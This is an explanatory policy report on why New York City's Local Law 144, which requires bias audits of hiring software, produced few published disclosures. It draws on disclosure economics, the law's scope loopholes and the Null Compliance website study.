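# Why AI disclosure mandates often produce little disclosure, and what frontier transparency laws can learn

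## What AI disclosure laws require and how they are meant to work

An AI disclosure mandate is a legal or institutional duty to publish or file specified information about an AI system that an organisation uses or builds. New York City's Local Law 144, which covers hiring software, is one of the earliest such mandates and the most closely studied. The city has enforced it since July 2023. An employer that relies on software to score, rank or recommend job applicants must have an independent auditor calculate each year how the software treats men and women and people of different races. The employer must then post a summary of the results on its website and tell applicants that it uses the software.

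New York employers have posted few summaries, even though hiring software of this kind is common. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study by researchers at Cornell University and the institute Data & Society, counted 18 audit reports on the websites of 391 employers, which student investigators searched in the autumn of 2023. Nobody outside the firms can tell how many of the employers without a posted report were breaking the law.

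The reasons the New York law yielded little disclosure matter beyond hiring. A handful of newer laws also rely heavily on disclosure, and they apply to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models. The people who write and enforce those laws can learn a good deal from New York if the trouble lies in the law's definitions, its enforcement, the choice of auditor or the place of filing, but little if it is peculiar to recruitment.

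### From a mandate to a disclosure that someone uses

Five things have to happen before a disclosure mandate does anyone any good:

1. The firm recognises that the law covers it. This depends on the scope test, the rule that decides which firms, tools or events fall under the mandate.
2. The firm produces the information. Sometimes the information already sits in a file. Local Law 144 demands a fresh measurement, so the firm also needs data and an auditor willing to take the job.
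3. The firm publishes the result where its intended readers can find it.
4. Someone checks that the disclosure exists and is accurate.
5. Someone acts on it. An applicant goes elsewhere, say, or an agency opens an investigation, or the firm drops the tool.

Most of the possible reasons for a lack of visible disclosure arise in the first three steps. *Null Compliance* lists seven reasons why an investigator might find nothing on an employer's site. The employer may not use such a tool. If it does, it may not have heard of the law or may have decided that the law doesn't cover its tool. It may still be looking for an auditor, in what was then a new field, or may have completed an audit but judged it safer not to publish it. It may have told candidates about the tool by email or post, which the law allows. Or it may have put its disclosures on an obscure page of its website.

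Some of these employers are breaking the law and some are not, but outsiders cannot tell which because they do not know whether the duty to disclose applied to each employer. The term "null compliance" in the study's title describes this state of public knowledge, in which outsiders cannot call a missing disclosure a violation.

Even when a firm has posted everything, the checking and acting that should follow can fail. An accurate audit can't influence applicants who don't read it. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the New York State Comptroller concluded in December 2025 that New York City's enforcement of the law was "ineffective".

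### The provisions of Local Law 144

The New York City Council passed Local Law 144 in November 2021, and the mayor returned it unsigned. The law took effect on 1 January 2023, but the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection was still writing the detailed rules and did not begin enforcement until 5 July. The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) includes the statute, the final rule and the agency's answers to common questions.

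The statute calls the software an automated employment decision tool, or AEDT, and defines it as a program, derived from machine learning, statistics, data analytics or AI, that issues a score, classification or recommendation and serves to "substantially assist or replace" human discretion in hiring or promotion. The law's scope depends heavily on how the city defined that quoted phrase. The law covers screening at any stage, not just the final decision, but it excludes software that searches for people who have not yet applied. The job must be linked to an office in the city, though part-time attendance there is enough.

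An employer may not use an AEDT unless an independent auditor has audited it for bias within the past year. An auditor counts as independent if it has not helped build, distribute or use the tool and has no job with, or financial interest in, the employer or the vendor. The employer or the vendor hires the auditor, so the audit fee evidently does not count as a financial interest. The city keeps no list of approved auditors.

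The audit should normally use historical data, meaning records of how the tool has treated real candidates. Employers that use the same tool can pool their records, even if they are not hiring for similar jobs. An employer can rely on a pooled audit if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool before. Where the records are too thin for a "statistically significant" audit, the auditor may substitute test data, but the city has set neither a threshold for significance nor any standard for test data. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, point out that different ways of constructing the test data could produce very different results, and that the rules do not specify whether the audit should examine the tool alone or the whole hiring process around it. The city also forbids auditors to infer a candidate's race or sex from other information, so a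 firm that never asked its applicants about either may have thousands of records that an auditor cannot use.

The published summary must give the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of applicants and the results for each group, and the number of people whose sex or race the auditor did not know. It must also give the date the employer began using the tool. The employer must post this information in the employment section of its website, directly or through a link, and keep it there for at least six months after last using the tool.

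Candidates who live in the city must also receive notice at least ten business days before the employer uses the tool on them. The notice must name the qualifications and characteristics the tool will assess and explain how to request an alternative selection process or an accommodation. This law does not require the employer to grant an alternative. A general notice on the careers page is enough, so an applicant who goes straight to a job advert may never see it.

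Fines are small, at up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one. Each day of using an unaudited tool is a separate violation, and so is each failure to notify a candidate. *Null Compliance* puts the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year, or $1,500 a day for 365 days. By comparison, the European Union's Digital Services Act, which requires very large online platforms to undergo yearly independent audits, allows fines of up to 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

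Enforcement starts with complaints. The city asks complainants for details including the tool's name and type, but the notice to candidates need not include the name. An applicant who received no notice has even less information. Discrimination claims go to a different body, the city's Commission on Human Rights.

The law sets no minimum acceptable result, so an employer whose audit comes out badly may post it and keep using the tool, subject to ordinary anti-discrimination laws. It also creates no central repository, so anyone who wants to compare audits has to find them site by site. Its duties fall on employers, while the vendors who build and maintain most of these tools have none. *Null Compliance* attributes this partly to jurisdiction, since a city can regulate the employers within it but not software companies based elsewhere. As a result, employers are responsible for audits of tools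 whose inner workings they often cannot see.

### The impact ratio and the four-fifths rule

The main number in a bias audit is the impact ratio. For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate, which is the share of the group's applicants that the tool advances, and divides it by the highest selection rate of any group. If 100 men and 100 women apply and the tool advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women, the selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4. The impact ratio is then 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8 for women and 1 for men, the group with the highest rate.

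Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb from federal employment law, an impact ratio below 0.8 is a sign of possible discrimination that warrants a closer look. The ratio for women in the example is exactly 0.8. If the tool had advanced only 39 of them, the ratio would have been 0.78, below the threshold. The ratio alone neither proves discrimination nor rules it out. Local Law 144 doesn't mention the four-fifths rule, but it makes employers publish the figures that a lawyer or investigator would use to apply it.

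Many tools score applicants instead of selecting them. For these tools, the auditor replaces the selection rate with a "scoring rate," the share of each group that scored above the median for all applicants. This measure is crude, because a tool could put equal shares of men and women above the median, for a perfect ratio of 1, and still fill the top tenth of its ranking almost entirely with men. An employer that interviews only the top tenth would see almost no women, and the audit would not show it.

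Auditors must calculate the ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for the two combined. The city's example, a tool that scores 168 applicants for "culture fit", shows why the combination matters. Women have a ratio of 0.82, which is above the line. White applicants have a ratio of 0.58 against Hispanic applicants. Only 25% of Asian women score above the median, compared with 75% of Hispanic men, which gives Asian women a ratio of 0.33. But the example includes only 12 Asian women, and if one more had scored above the median, their ratio would have been 0.44. Ratios for small groups are unstable, and the rules let an auditor omit the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, provided the summary gives the group's size and rate and justifies the omission.

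Both the categories and the four-fifths rule come from federal policies that the government is now withdrawing. The city took its sex and race categories from the EEO-1, a form on which employers report the make-up of their workforce to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency for job discrimination. Hsu (2026) reports in *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* that the commission proposed in July 2026 to abolish the form and voted 2–1 in December to end the reporting. The four-fifths rule belongs to a set of federal guidelines on employee selection. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) declared that those guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of civil rights law. The EEOC plans to rescind them, and the law firm Ogletree reports a projected effective date of January 2027. The city's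 calculation stays the same because the city wrote the formula into its own rule, but the federal changes affect how much an employer has to fear from a low number.

### The theory of change

A law that doesn't require anyone to fix a biased tool has to work indirectly. *Null Compliance* describes the intended mechanism as a mix of transparency, applicants' choices and the risk of federal enforcement. Applicants are meant to read the audits and avoid employers whose tools treat people like them badly. Those employers, short of candidates and worried about the EEOC, would then demand fairer tools from their vendors or stop using such tools, which would give vendors a reason to compete on fairness. Reputation presumably adds to the pressure, since few large employers would want a news story about an impact ratio of 0.5 on their own careers page.

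To use the audit, applicants must find it before they apply, understand a table of ratios, and have somewhere else to apply. Even then, they lack the most important comparison, because no law requires employers to publish the same figures for human recruiters. A woman who learns that a tool has an impact ratio of 0.85 for women cannot tell whether the person who would otherwise read her application does better or worse. If the audit pooled data from several firms, the ratio may also be a poor guide to how the tool performs at the employer she is considering.

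Federal enforcement was probably the stronger threat in 2021, and it has faded, but employers still face legal risk under state law. New York State has amended its human rights law to expressly ban any neutral-looking practice that has a discriminatory effect, whatever the employer intended (Paul Weiss, 2026). A poor ratio in an audit could still become evidence in a state case. That risk can push an employer to choose a fairer tool, but it can equally push the employer to keep the audit private.

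*Null Compliance* is more hopeful about a way the law can work even if nobody reads the audits. To comply, an employer has to measure what its software does, discuss the results internally, and ask whether it needs the software in the first place. If much of the law's benefit comes this way, a count of published audits will understate it, because an employer that examined its tool and abandoned it has nothing to post.

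## When it pays a firm not to disclose

### Why silence should look like bad news

Some economists argue that disclosure mandates should be unnecessary, at least where the law already forbids lying. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, illustrated the argument with a seller of boxed apples. Buyers know that a box can hold anywhere from 0 to 100 apples and that the seller knows the exact number. The seller may print that number on the box, print something vague but true such as "at least six", or print nothing.

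Suppose a box of apples has no label. Buyers can rule out that it holds 100, because they pay more for a full box and a seller with 100 would have printed the number. A seller with 99 then has the best of the remaining boxes and gains by printing 99. The same reasoning applies to 98, 97 and so on, until only the empty box remains. Buyers who follow this reasoning will pay nothing for an unlabelled box, so every seller with even one apple prints the number. Economists call this unravelling.

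Milgrom (1981) proved a more general version in *Good News and Bad News*. In it, a salesman knows several facts about a product and can hide any of them but cannot misreport them. Since the salesman can always reveal everything, buyers' estimate of the product never ends up below what the full facts would support. Rational buyers are also right on average, so their estimate can't be too high either, and they end up knowing everything that matters to their decision.

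If the theory of voluntary disclosure held for hiring software, an employer whose tool had an impact ratio of 0.98 would publish its audit without any law. An employer at 0.95 would follow, to avoid looking worse than it was, and so on down the scale. Applicants would then assume that an employer with no audit on its careers page used a badly biased tool.

### The assumption that fails

In Grossman's example, buyers know that the seller has counted the apples. Milgrom explicitly makes the corresponding assumption that the buyer can verify both the facts in the salesman's report and the claim "I have reported everything I know". An applicant looking at a New York careers page can't verify that the employer has reported everything it knows, because many employers have no automated tool and so have nothing to publish. Their pages look the same as the page of an employer that is hiding a bad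 result.

The accounting scholar Ronald Dye modelled the effects of this kind of doubt in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985), which asked why managers hold back information that would move the share price without changing the firm's future earnings. In Dye's model, as *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) summarises it, some people have no evidence and those who have some can pretend to have none, so unravelling stops partway.

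Suppose a quarter of apple sellers never counted the apples in their boxes, buyers can't tell which sellers these are, and every number from 0 to 100 is equally likely. Of twelve sellers, three haven't counted, and their boxes hold 50 apples on average. Of the nine who have counted, about three have fewer than 33 apples, with an average of about 17. If those three also stay silent, the six unlabelled boxes hold about 33 apples on average, so buyers will pay for 33 apples. A seller with 20 apples therefore does better by staying silent than by printing the number, while a seller with 40 still prints it.

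Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026), in *Random Disclosure Costs*, give the general equation for this cut-off. If q is the share of sellers with nothing to report, and disclosure costs nothing, the equation for the apples reduces to

cut-off = 100 × √q ÷ (1 + √q)

The cut-off below which sellers stay silent is 23 apples when 9% of sellers have nothing to report, 33 when 25% do and 47 when 81% do. It never passes the average, 50. So doubt about which employers have a tool can explain silence from those with below-average results, but not from those with above-average results. The comparison is rough because it assumes that applicants regard an employer without a tool as about average. On this model alone, New York should have seen many more good audits than it did.

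Adding a cost of disclosure helps to close the gap. If disclosure costs the seller the price of 20 apples, and a quarter of sellers still have nothing to report, the cut-off rises from 33 to about 56, so even some sellers with better-than-average boxes stay silent. Bertomeu and colleagues use "cost" broadly, to include the expense of collecting and verifying information and the risk of being sued over it. In their model, a penalty for silence is a negative cost, which lowers the cut-off.

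Contrary to a common claim, a cost of disclosure isn't always enough to produce strategic silence. Where disastrous outcomes are common, silence can look so bad that firms will disclose despite the cost. Bertomeu and colleagues fitted their model to managers' earnings forecasts and found many negative surprises, which the classic models would rule out. They attribute these to disclosure costs that differ between firms and that outsiders can't see. The same explanation would allow for an occasional employer that publishes a poor audit because it has little to lose.

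A mandate could in principle make this assumption hold. If the public knew exactly which employers had to publish an audit, a missing one would be a visible violation, and applicants could assume the worst, as Grossman's buyers do. Under Local Law 144 the public doesn't know this, largely because of how the city defined the tools the law covers.

### The three-part scope test

The law covers software that an employer uses to "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. The final rule from the City of New York gives that phrase three meanings, any one of which is enough:

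1. The employer relies solely on the tool's output, such as a score, tag or ranking, and considers nothing else.
2. The employer uses the output as one of several criteria and gives it more weight than any other.
3. The employer uses the output to overrule conclusions that it drew from other factors, including a human decision.

Suppose an employer ranks applicants on three criteria: a software tool's score counts for 40% of the total, a recruiter's rating of the CV for 35% and a written test for 25%. The tool has the largest weight, so the law covers it and the employer needs an audit. If the employer swaps the first two weights, giving the recruiter's rating 40% and the tool's score 35%, the law no longer applies, as long as the score can't overrule the other criteria. The employer then needs neither an audit nor a notice, even though the same software is scoring the same applicants. Giving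 the tool and the recruiter 40% each would also avoid the law, because the score would no longer outweigh every other criterion.

The employer may not even have to change its formula. The rule doesn't define "criterion", so the employer could go back to the original weights and merge the recruiter's rating and the test into one "human assessment" worth 60%. The tool's 40% would then no longer be the largest weight, but every applicant's total would be the same as before. A tribunal might reject such an obvious relabelling, but only if a case reached it.

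A criterion's nominal weight is also a poor guide to its influence on the ranking. Suppose the recruiter's ratings bunch between 70 and 80 out of 100, as ratings often do, while the tool's scores run from 20 to 90. With a weight of 40%, the recruiter's ratings can separate two applicants by at most 4 points, while the tool's scores, with a weight of 35%, can separate them by up to 24.5. The tool falls outside the law even though it has far more influence on the order than the recruiter does.

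Lawyers quickly noticed the loophole. *New York Lawmakers Aim to Close Loopholes in NYC's AI Bias Audit* (2024), by the employment law firm Fisher Phillips, said that employers who keep human managers in the predominant role "can properly note that they are not covered". It described two bills then before the state legislature that would have covered any tool that helps humans make employment decisions. It also warned that a California proposal, which would have applied only where AI was a "controlling factor", could create the same loophole.

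Some employers had already acted on this reading. For *NYC AI Audit Law*, a September 2023 article in the Cybersecurity Law Report, Fleischer-Black interviewed lawyers and auditors about the shortage of published audits. Paul White, an auditor at Resolution Economics, said that several clients had put audits aside after the city published its final definition in April 2023. They reasoned that the law didn't apply because their staff were involved enough in the decisions.

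That reasoning is weaker when software removes applicants before a human looks at them. An employer may receive hundreds of CVs for one job and let the software cut them to 30. K.C. Halm, a lawyer at Davis Wright Tremaine, told Fleischer-Black that this is arguably sole reliance on the tool's output, because the removed applicants were rejected on their scores alone. Jey Kumarasamy of Luminos Law added that recruiters often don't manually review all of the lowest-ranked applications. If Halm is right, the law covers many tools that employers treat as outside it. But employers apply the scope test to themselves, with no outside check, a practice this report calls self-scoping. Whether a tool is covered depends on the weights and the recruiters' habits, which don't appear on a website.

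### Weighing the audit against the fine

An employer that accepts that the law covers its tool can still choose between complying and risking a fine. If it cares only about money, it will publish when

audit cost + expected liability from publishing < chance of detection × fine

The expected liability is the chance that a published result leads to a legal claim, multiplied by the claim's cost. Strictly, only the liability added by publishing counts, because an applicant can sue over a biased tool whether or not the employer has published an audit of it.

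For the fine, take the yearly maximum of $547,500 that *Null Compliance* calculates for one violation a day. (The exact figure is $1,000 lower, because the statute caps the first violation at $500.)

| Chance of detection | Expected fine for a year's violation |
| --- | --- |
| 1% | $5,475 |
| 5% | $27,375 |
| 10% | $54,750 |
| 25% | $136,875 |
| 50% | $273,750 |
| 100% | $547,500 |

An employer would probably expect to pay less than this. The statute lets a tribunal charge as little as $500 for each later violation, so the fines for a full year could be about $182,000 even if detection were certain. The city would also have to prove which days the employer used the tool. If a complaint led to proof of ten days' use, the fine could not exceed $14,000, and a 10% chance of paying it is an expected cost of at most $1,400. Missed notices could raise the total, since each is a separate violation.

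The other side of the inequality is the cost of complying. Assume for illustration that an audit costs $20,000. For the cost of a claim, a rough guide is the $365,000 that the tutoring company iTutorGroup agreed to pay in 2023 to settle the EEOC's first case over algorithmic hiring bias. The company's software automatically rejected all older applicants, so the case isn't typical, but the settlement gives a sense of scale. If publishing a bad ratio carries a 10% chance of a similar settlement, the expected liability is $36,500 and the total cost of complying is $56,500. The employer then publishes only if it thinks the chance of detection is above about 10%. An employer with a good result and no added liability pays only for the audit, so it publishes if it thinks that chance is above about 4%.

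Between those two rates, employers publish only their good results. Moderate enforcement could therefore make hiring tools look fairer in public audits than they are. A larger potential claim widens the gap between the rates. With a 10% chance of a $5 million class action, publishing a bad result would make financial sense only if the employer saw at least a 95% chance of detection. If the claim were much above $5 million, even certain detection would not be enough.

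An employer learns its result only after paying the auditor, so the $20,000 no longer affects whether it publishes. It will compare only the liability from publishing with the expected fine for not publishing. An employer can thus commission an audit in good faith, dislike the results and rationally withhold them, as auditors say some clients have done.

Publishing is also risky for employers with decent numbers, because an employer with a ratio above 0.8 can still be sued. James Sherer, a lawyer at BakerHostetler, told Fleischer-Black that litigators and competitors could collect the published details for their own purposes.

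Self-scoping lowers the expected cost of not disclosing even further. If an employer sees an even chance that a tribunal would find its tool outside the law, the expected fine at a 10% chance of detection falls from $54,750 to $27,375. Changing the weights, as in the earlier example, may remove the fine altogether and require only a meeting. This limits what higher penalties could achieve. A fine ten times as large would make an audit more attractive than an open violation, but it would also make leaving the law's scope more attractive.

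The inequality assumes that firms weigh the fine like any other cost, but many obey laws without making that calculation. It also omits reputation, which could favor either disclosure or silence. Still, it shows that under New York's penalties an employer could easily conclude, on legal advice, that it risks less money by staying silent than by disclosing.

### Choosing not to know

An employer that skips the audit has no bad number to publish, saves the fee, and leaves no document for a litigant to obtain. *Null Compliance* calls this deliberate ignorance and traces the idea to the social scientist Donald Campbell, who wrote in 1969 about "trapped administrators" with an interest in preventing research on their own programmes. Scholars of environmental policy have similarly described a race between firms trying to escape monitoring and the people who monitor them.

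Under New York State's human rights law, an employer can be liable for a biased tool even if it never measured the bias. Not measuring mainly makes it less likely that someone else can prove the bias. But the employer also loses the chance to find and fix the problem before an applicant sues, so a firm that expects close scrutiny is probably better off measuring.

In Dye's model, the share of people with nothing to report is fixed. Under Local Law 144, it depends partly on employers' choices, and those who choose to stay ignorant make everyone else's silence look more innocent. Employers can also stop using AI tools for New York jobs. Kumarasamy had heard companies discuss doing this, although he didn't know whether any had. An employer that did so would be complying with the law, but from outside it would look the same as one that had refused to run an audit.

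### Rewarding firms that come forward

Economists have also studied how to make reporting attractive to people with something to hide. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) adds self-reporting to the standard model of law enforcement, in which an agency catches only some violators. In the expanded model, self-reporting has the advantages of saving the agency resources, because it doesn't have to detect people who report themselves, and of giving those people a certain penalty instead of an uncertain one.

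An agency can encourage firms to report their own violations by fining those that do slightly less than they would expect to pay for hiding a violation. Suppose it catches one violator in ten and fines each $500,000. A firm that hides a violation expects to pay $50,000, so a fine just under $50,000 for firms that come forward gives it a reason to report. Breaking the rule still costs almost as much as before, so the policy weakens deterrence very little.

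New York's law has no such discount. The city doesn't fine an employer for publishing a terrible ratio, but the employer may be handing evidence to a plaintiff or another agency. The city sets the penalty for not publishing, but it can't limit the consequences of publishing, which depend mostly on courts and other regulators. *Null Compliance* notes that no federal body had offered a safe harbour, meaning a promise of legal protection, to employers that conduct audits under a local law.

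A safe harbour would reduce the liability term in the inequality, which is usually the largest term for an employer with a bad result. But if publishing the audit shielded the employer from all claims, applicants whom the tool had unfairly rejected would lose a remedy. A narrower protection, which stopped plaintiffs from using the audit itself as evidence but left their claims alone, would harm applicants less. It would also reassure employers less, because plaintiffs could still use the published ratio to work out where to look for other evidence.

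Firms sometimes do more than the law requires, and *Null Compliance* gives several reasons why. A cautious employer may publish an audit because it isn't sure whether the law applies, or because a good result makes it look better than its competitors. Auditors also have reason to market audits to firms that don't legally need them. In the inequality, the liability from publishing a good result can be negative, meaning that the employer benefits from publishing and may do so even if the expected fine is zero.

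Over-compliance helps applicants by giving them more information. But some published audits may then come from employers that the law never covered, so researchers cannot reliably treat the number of audits as a minimum for the number of covered employers.

### The wider dispute over disclosure laws

The best-known criticism of disclosure mandates concerns the reader rather than the firm. The legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argue in *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014) that mandated disclosure fails so regularly, in fields from lending to medicine, that lawmakers should stop relying on it. In their account, people receive too many disclosures to read, often can't understand the ones they do read, and so make no better decisions. Lawmakers keep adding more because a disclosure rule looks cheap and provokes less opposition than a direct restriction.

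*Null Compliance* reviews research that gives this view a fair amount of support. Computer scientists have estimated that reading the privacy disclosures a person encounters would take hundreds of hours a year. Disclosures can also backfire. In one line of research on hiring, equal-opportunity statements reduced applications from minority job seekers. In another, they encouraged minority applicants to reveal information about themselves that led to discrimination against them.

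Limited attention also undermines the unravelling argument. Milgrom analysed a buyer who can take in only a few of a salesman's facts, and found an equilibrium in which the salesman always reports the most favourable ones. The buyer knows this and discounts the report accordingly, but never learns the other facts. A longer disclosure does not help such a reader, but a law that specifies the few numbers a firm must report could, because the firm no longer chooses them. Local Law 144 does this in part by prescribing the impact ratio.

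Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil had argued more hopefully in *Full Disclosure* (2007) that transparency policies can work when people can use the information in decisions they already make, and when the organisations disclosing it notice and respond to the change in people's behaviour. The standard example is a restaurant hygiene grade posted by the door. Diners see it when they are choosing where to eat, understand it at a glance and can go to the restaurant next door instead, so the owner has a reason to clean the kitchen.

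A bias audit under Local Law 144 has few of these qualities, since applicants have to search for it and then work out what it means. Fung, Graham and Weil would therefore have little reason to expect much from it, and the two camps agree more about this law than their general positions suggest. They would disagree about the remedy, since one camp would redesign the disclosure and the other would drop it and regulate the tools directly.

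The objection that people don't read disclosures is weaker when the intended reader is a specialist. A regulator, journalist or plaintiff's lawyer can spend a day on a document that an applicant would never open, and can act on it for the benefit of people who haven't read it. But specialists can do this only if firms disclose something. Ben-Shahar and Schneider worry that people get more disclosures than they can take in, whereas most New York employers gave applicants no audit at all.

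## Searches of employers' websites for the required disclosures

*Null Compliance*, the first large search for the documents that Local Law 144 requires, found 18 audit reports among 391 employers. The researchers worked with Consumer Reports, a nonprofit that tests products and campaigns for consumers. They had people, rather than software, search the employers' websites as job applicants would, which also tested whether an applicant who wanted an audit could find one.

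### How the researchers searched

In July 2023, a week after enforcement began, the researchers started collecting any bias audits they could find. By early August they had 19, 14 from employers and five from software vendors.

For the main study, the researchers listed 568 employers. Most had hired Cornell graduates from the classes of 2021 and 2022, and the researchers added the country's top 100 internship providers and the employers from their July search. They then removed employers that had no presence in the United States or were based far from New York, which left 511, and picked 391 at random.

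Employers that recruit Cornell graduates mostly offer professional jobs, so the study is weak evidence about shops, warehouses or restaurants, where the use of hiring software may be quite different. Including the employers from the July search probably raised the count, because the researchers already knew that these employers had published audits. If all 14 were still on the list after it was cut to 511, a random draw of 391 would include about 11 of them. The other 380 employers would then have published only about seven of the 18 reports, a rate of 2% instead of 5%. The effect could be smaller, since some of the 14 may have belonged on the list anyway as recruiters of Cornell graduates.

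The searchers were 155 Cornell undergraduates, who took part for extra credit after an hour of training. Between 24 October and 9 November 2023, each student spent up to 30 minutes on each of four assigned employers, looking through its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed profiles. The students made about 620 searches, or 1.6 per employer, which means many employers had only one searcher. The researchers told the students to record anything that might conceivably be an audit or a notice, then checked each find and discarded the wrong ones.

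The students didn't apply for any jobs, because the researchers wanted to protect them from adverse consequences. The students therefore couldn't see notices that employers send only after someone applies, so the count of notices is a weaker measure than the count of audits.

Consumer Reports then emailed the employers twice to ask whether the students had missed anything. The second round, from 19 December to 10 January, consisted of 387 messages. Twenty-six employers completed the survey and another 15 responded another way. The replies revealed two audits that the researchers hadn't seen. Applying that rate, two in 26, to the whole sample would mean the students missed about 30 audits, far more than they found, but this estimate is probably much too high because employers with an audit to show had more reason to answer. Still, the two audits show that the count has errors in both directions.

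### What they found

| Employers | Number | Audit reports | Notices |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 (5%) | 12 (4%) |
| Without open jobs there | 124 | 4 (3%) | 1 (1%) |
| All | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

The 267 employers with open jobs in the city are the better group to judge by, because notices usually appear alongside job listings. Even in this group, the researchers found no audit for 253 employers.

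Only 11 employers published both an audit and a notice that met the researchers' reading of the law. By subtraction, seven had an audit without such a notice, which may be legal if they notify candidates by email. Two had a notice without such an audit. Those two come closest to a visible violation in the data, because an employer that announces its use of an automated employment decision tool has largely conceded that the law applies. However, a student may have failed to find the audit.

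Of the 26 employers that completed the survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Their answer doesn't show whether they have no hiring software or use it but have decided that the law doesn't cover it.

### The missing denominator

Fourteen audits from 267 employers is about 5%, but 5% is not a compliance rate. A compliance rate is the share of covered firms that comply, and nobody outside the firms knows how many of the 267 the law covers. If every audit came from a covered firm, then

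compliance rate = share of employers with an audit ÷ share of employers that the law covers

| Share of the 267 that the law covers | Covered firms | Compliance rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 14 | 100% |
| 10% | 27 | 52% |
| 25% | 67 | 21% |
| 50% | 134 | 10% |
| 100% | 267 | 5% |

The website search is equally consistent with very different compliance rates, depending on how many of these employers the law covers. If it covers a tenth of them, about half of the covered firms complied within four months of the start of enforcement, which would be a respectable record for a new rule with small fines. If it covers half of them, the researchers found no disclosures from nine out of ten covered firms.

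The survey replies offer one way to estimate how many employers the law covers. Three of the 26 employers, or about 12%, said the law applied to them in some way. If the same share held for all 267, about 31 would be covered and the compliance rate would be about 45%. But this estimate relies on employers' own statements about whether the law covers them, which are what an outsider needs to check. An employer that knew it was breaking the law would also have had little reason to answer a consumer group's questionnaire.

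The numerator is uncertain too, because some employers publish an audit while denying that they have to. One audit in the study came with a long disclaimer to that effect. More recently, the accounting firm PwC (2026) posted an audit, completed in May 2026, of a tool it had not yet begun to use, and reserved the right to argue that its use of the tool falls outside the law. Some auditors also leave open whether the law applies. The auditor of a plagiarism detector made by HackerRank, which sells coding tests to employers, assessed it "as though it were" a covered tool and declined to decide whether it was one. If four of the 14 audits in the study came from firms outside the law, the compliance rate in the 10% row would fall from 52% to 37%.

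*Null Compliance* therefore reports the number of employers that affirmatively complied and gives no rate of non-compliance. The same difficulty would affect any attempt to track the law's effects over time. If a repeat of the search found 28 audits instead of 14, employers might have become more law-abiding, or the same fraction might be complying while twice as many use hiring software. A fall to seven could mean that more employers were defying the law or that some had stopped using the software.

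### Weighing the explanations for a missing audit

*Null Compliance* lists seven possible explanations for a missing disclosure. They are not equally likely, and there is some evidence on most of them.

An employer may have no automated tool. Surveys suggest that AI is common in recruitment and spreading, but *Null Compliance* found no reliable figure for the share of employers that use tools the law covers. Some employers avoid these tools in New York because of the law. One company told the researchers that it uses them elsewhere but not for jobs in the city. Michael Schulman, a lawyer at Morrison & Foerster, said in Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) that he had heard of employers abandoning AI processes they had used.

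Employers' ignorance of the law is harder to assess. Paradox.ai, which sells recruiting software, told Columbia News Service that many of its clients had contacted it with concerns after the law came in. A fair number of the employers that buy these tools had evidently heard of the law, though smaller employers may not have.

Many of the audits are probably missing because employers decided that the law did not apply to them, and some of those decisions seem to rest on a mistake. The students found careers pages stating that the employer did not rely *solely* on automated tools. Such an employer can still be covered, because the law also applies when a tool's score counts for more than any other criterion. A February 2024 article from SHRM, a professional association for human resources staff, made the same error, describing the law as covering only tools used without human oversight. An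 employer that relied on that description could have concluded in good faith that it had nothing to publish.

Some employers may not have posted an audit in the autumn of 2023 because they were still looking for an auditor. But researchers had found few audits even a year later, which suggests that this was never the main reason.

A website search can offer only indirect evidence that an employer commissioned an audit and then withheld it. The researchers knew of one employer that had posted an audit and taken it down before the students began searching. An archived copy shows impact ratios below 0.8 for two demographic groups. The employer didn't reply to the researchers' questions about it. The employer may have stopped using the tool, but the law requires the summary to stay up for six months after the last use. If the employer had used the tool after enforcement began on 5 July, a summary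 should still have been on its website in October, unless the law had never applied to it.

*Null Compliance* gives a single list of explanations for missing notices and missing audits. One item, that the employer sent the notice by email or post, can explain only a missing notice. The remaining item, that the document was posted somewhere obscure, can explain either.

The list omits employers that know the law applies to them but don't commission an audit, a possibility *Null Compliance* acknowledges elsewhere. Amanda Blair, a lawyer at Fisher Phillips, described something close to this in the SHRM article. She said that disclosing could expose an employer to scrutiny, whereas an employer that waited until the city was enforcing the law "in earnest" would know which tools the city considered covered. Guru Sethupathy, whose company FairNow conducts bias audits, thought the narrow scope, the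 duty to publish and the small fines together were a "perfect combination to elicit noncompliance". These are opinions from people who advise employers, but they fit the incentives the penalties create.

### Finding and recognising the documents

Employers must post the audit summary in a "clear and conspicuous manner", but the students found the documents in page footers, in FAQs, behind drop-down menus and in PDFs they had to download. They often found nothing in the 30 minutes, after clicking through an average of 17 pages looking for a notice and 19 looking for an audit. They described the work as time-consuming and frustrating.

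Many of the employers presumably had nothing to find, so these failed searches don't prove that the documents were hard to find. They do show what an applicant has to go through before giving up, still not knowing whether the employer uses a tool. The two audits that emerged only from the emails are better evidence of poor placement, since trained people had looked for them and failed.

Even a student who found a promising document often couldn't tell what it was. Large employers' websites contain privacy notices, financial audits, diversity reports and audits of bias in pay, any of which might be mistaken for a required disclosure. Only 31% of the documents that students flagged as possible bias audits were bias audits, and apparently only 20% of those flagged as possible notices were notices. Students were told to record anything plausible, which lowered both figures, so they overstate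 how often a careful applicant would be misled. But employers caused some of the confusion. Several of the supposed notices were statements that the employer did *not* use automated tools.

The researchers judged that none of the 18 audit reports explained enough for an applicant to decide whether to apply. Most were tables with very little commentary, and the law does not require employers to explain even that a lower impact ratio means a larger disparity. Only three of the 13 notices mentioned what types of data the tool collected and used.

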